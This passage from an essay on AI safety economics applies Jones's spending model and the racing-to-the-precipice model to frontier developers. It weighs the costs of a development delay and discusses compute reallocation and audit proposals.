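Jones therefore adds the effectiveness of the spending to his model. People divide their income y between consumption and x, the amount they spend on reducing the risk. If δ(x) is the chance of catastrophe, V the value of surviving and β the weight people give to the future, they maximize

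u(y − x) + β[1 − δ(x)]V

With c = y − x as consumption and s as the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/[u′(c)c]

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term is the value of survival divided by what people consume in the period. Suppose the period is ten years, survival is worth 11 times that consumption, and the risk is 1%. The best share is then about 2% if η is 0.2 and about 0.2% if η is 0.02.

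In most of the cases Jones considers, the best amount to spend is at least 1% of GDP a year, even if people give no weight to future generations. In the United States, 1% of GDP is about $315 billion.

The next table shows a similar but simpler calculation. It covers ten years of spending and assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk. It ignores the fact that each further sacrifice hurts more than the last, so its highest figures are too high.

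| Yearly spending that halves the removable risk | Best yearly spending if the risk is 1% | Best yearly spending if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP | 0.5% of GDP | 0.9% of GDP |
| 1% of GDP | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| 2% of GDP | 1.9% | 8.5% |
| 5% of GDP | Nothing | 14.7% |

The case for a large safety budget is strongest when safety spending works moderately well or the danger is great. If safety work is very effective, a small budget is enough, and if it is very ineffective and the risk is small, the money is better spent elsewhere.

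If every frontier developer spent the same share on safety as Anthropic did that week in July, together they would spend roughly $10 billion to $14 billion a year on safety compute, or 0.03% to 0.04% of US GDP. Jones's 1% of GDP is more than 20 times that. Even someone who thinks safety spending is very effective (the table's first row) would want over ten times the current amount. A reader who puts the risk far below 1% could still think $10 billion is enough.

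The gap doesn't prove that developers could use another $300 billion well. That sum is more than a rough estimate of all the capex that went to frontier developers in 2026, and trained safety researchers are scarce. Some of the money would have to go to training people, securing data centers and defending against biological attacks and cyberattacks.

A slowdown is another way to spend on safety, since it gives up economic output to reduce risk, as happened in the pandemic. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, AI adds 5.4% to GDP by 2030. Delaying a gain of that size for six weeks costs about $200 billion. With each life valued at $10 million, the delay is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by at least 0.006 percentage points.

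Besides the economic loss, a delay could lead to deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If advanced AI would halve that rate, a six-week delay would lead to as many deaths as a 0.05% risk of death for everybody. To make up for both losses, the delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by nearly 0.06 percentage points, about ten times as much as for the economic loss alone. That is still a small fraction of the 15% to 25% chance of disaster that a commenter on StanislavKrym's post attributes to Amodei. But the delay reduces the risk only if someone uses the time to make AI safer.

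### Why rivals cut corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the temptation to skimp on safety in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

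A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind losing to a rival, and at 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses the safety level

s = μ/(ne)

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

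| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% |

These percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts. More teams and more enmity raise the danger. Larger differences in the teams' capability lower it, because skill then decides the race more often than cutting corners does. Backers who own shares in several developers may reduce enmity, since they still gain when another of their companies wins.

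In the model, knowing more about rivals' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. If everyone can see that the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e. If it were any more cautious, the runner-up could gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. For two teams with e and μ both equal to 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when capabilities become public. The model has no agreements or inspections, but in reality, information about rivals' safety could help developers trust each other enough to slow down.

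Another assumption in the model is that safety only slows a team down. But some safety work also raises sales, because businesses don't want an AI that breaks into other people's computers. Developers therefore have reasons to fix failures that customers notice today, but much weaker reasons to prevent a disaster that only a future AI could cause.

### Does a careful developer have to lead?

In this model, a leader that is further ahead can take more safety precautions without being overtaken. Amodei makes a related argument for staying at the frontier, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He believes a leading company has more of this influence, but admits that being ahead also speeds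 up the whole field.

He rejects a complete halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If one developer halted alone, its rivals would also carry on. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats a secondhand quote, apparently from Anthropic, that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve little else.

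Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic using figures in which a careful developer would succeed safely 80% of the time and its rivals 60% of the time. If the careful developer has a 30% chance of reaching advanced AI first, its presence raises the overall chance of a safe outcome from 60% to 66%. But if its presence also makes all developers rush, and this lowers each one's chance of succeeding safely by more than six points, the world would be safer without it.

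More generally, the careful developer makes the world safer if

qa + (1 − q)b > d

where q is its chance of winning, a is how much safer it is than its rivals were to begin with, b is how much its example improves them, and d is how much extra haste it causes. With q at 30%, a at 20 points and b at 5 points, the left side is 9.5 points.

If more spending raises q from 30% to 40%, the left side of the formula grows by a tenth of a − b, or 1.5 points. The better Anthropic's example works, the less it matters whether Anthropic or a rival wins. Safety is therefore a fairly weak reason to spend heavily on getting ahead, unless a larger lead also makes rivals copy Anthropic more. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason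 for Anthropic not to race. He also considers Anthropic's own standards inadequate, which means a small a, and thinks that its racing makes others race, which means a large d.

The delay gives some support to Amodei. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's share filing that the company would not slow down by itself. A month later it did, at least a little, and it was able to because it was ahead and had just raised $81 billion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had already responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. But that required no sacrifice, so a similar delay at OpenAI or SpaceX would be much better evidence that Anthropic's example works.

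The size of the delay counts against the argument. If a developer in such a strong position postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, its lead has done little for safety so far. Meanwhile, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

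Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than any American lead over China. If he is right, no company can get far enough ahead to be safe. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Someone who thinks a few more months of safety work would be enough will see far more value in having a careful company in the lead.

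Karpf objects to leaving the decision with any company, especially the one in the lead. Amodei also wants legislation, including mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous training runs. A law that binds every developer removes the main drawback of caution, which is losing ground to less careful rivals.

### Slowing down without buying less compute

Anthropic's compute contracts make it expensive to halt all research, because the company must pay most of its bills whether or not it trains a new model. At its third-quarter rate, a six-week halt would leave about $3 billion to $4 billion of compute idle.

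A developer can avoid this waste by using the chips for something else. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a hypothetical example in which a developer cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. That leaves 29% for everything else, including safety. If Anthropic moved a tenth of its compute to safety, its spending on safety compute would rise by about $4 billion a year, to more than triple what it seems to be now.

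Rivals would want proof that a developer had made the change. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every computing job and auditors check the logs. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on research compute but prefers rules that block more capable models until their safeguards improve, because such rules reward developers for making AI safer. Lifland prefers compute limits, arguing that the science of risk assessment is too immature for regulators to avoid disputed judgments about which models are safe. Once a developer reached a firm limit on capability research, it could use another $10 billion of chips to serve customers or support safety work, but not for more capability research.
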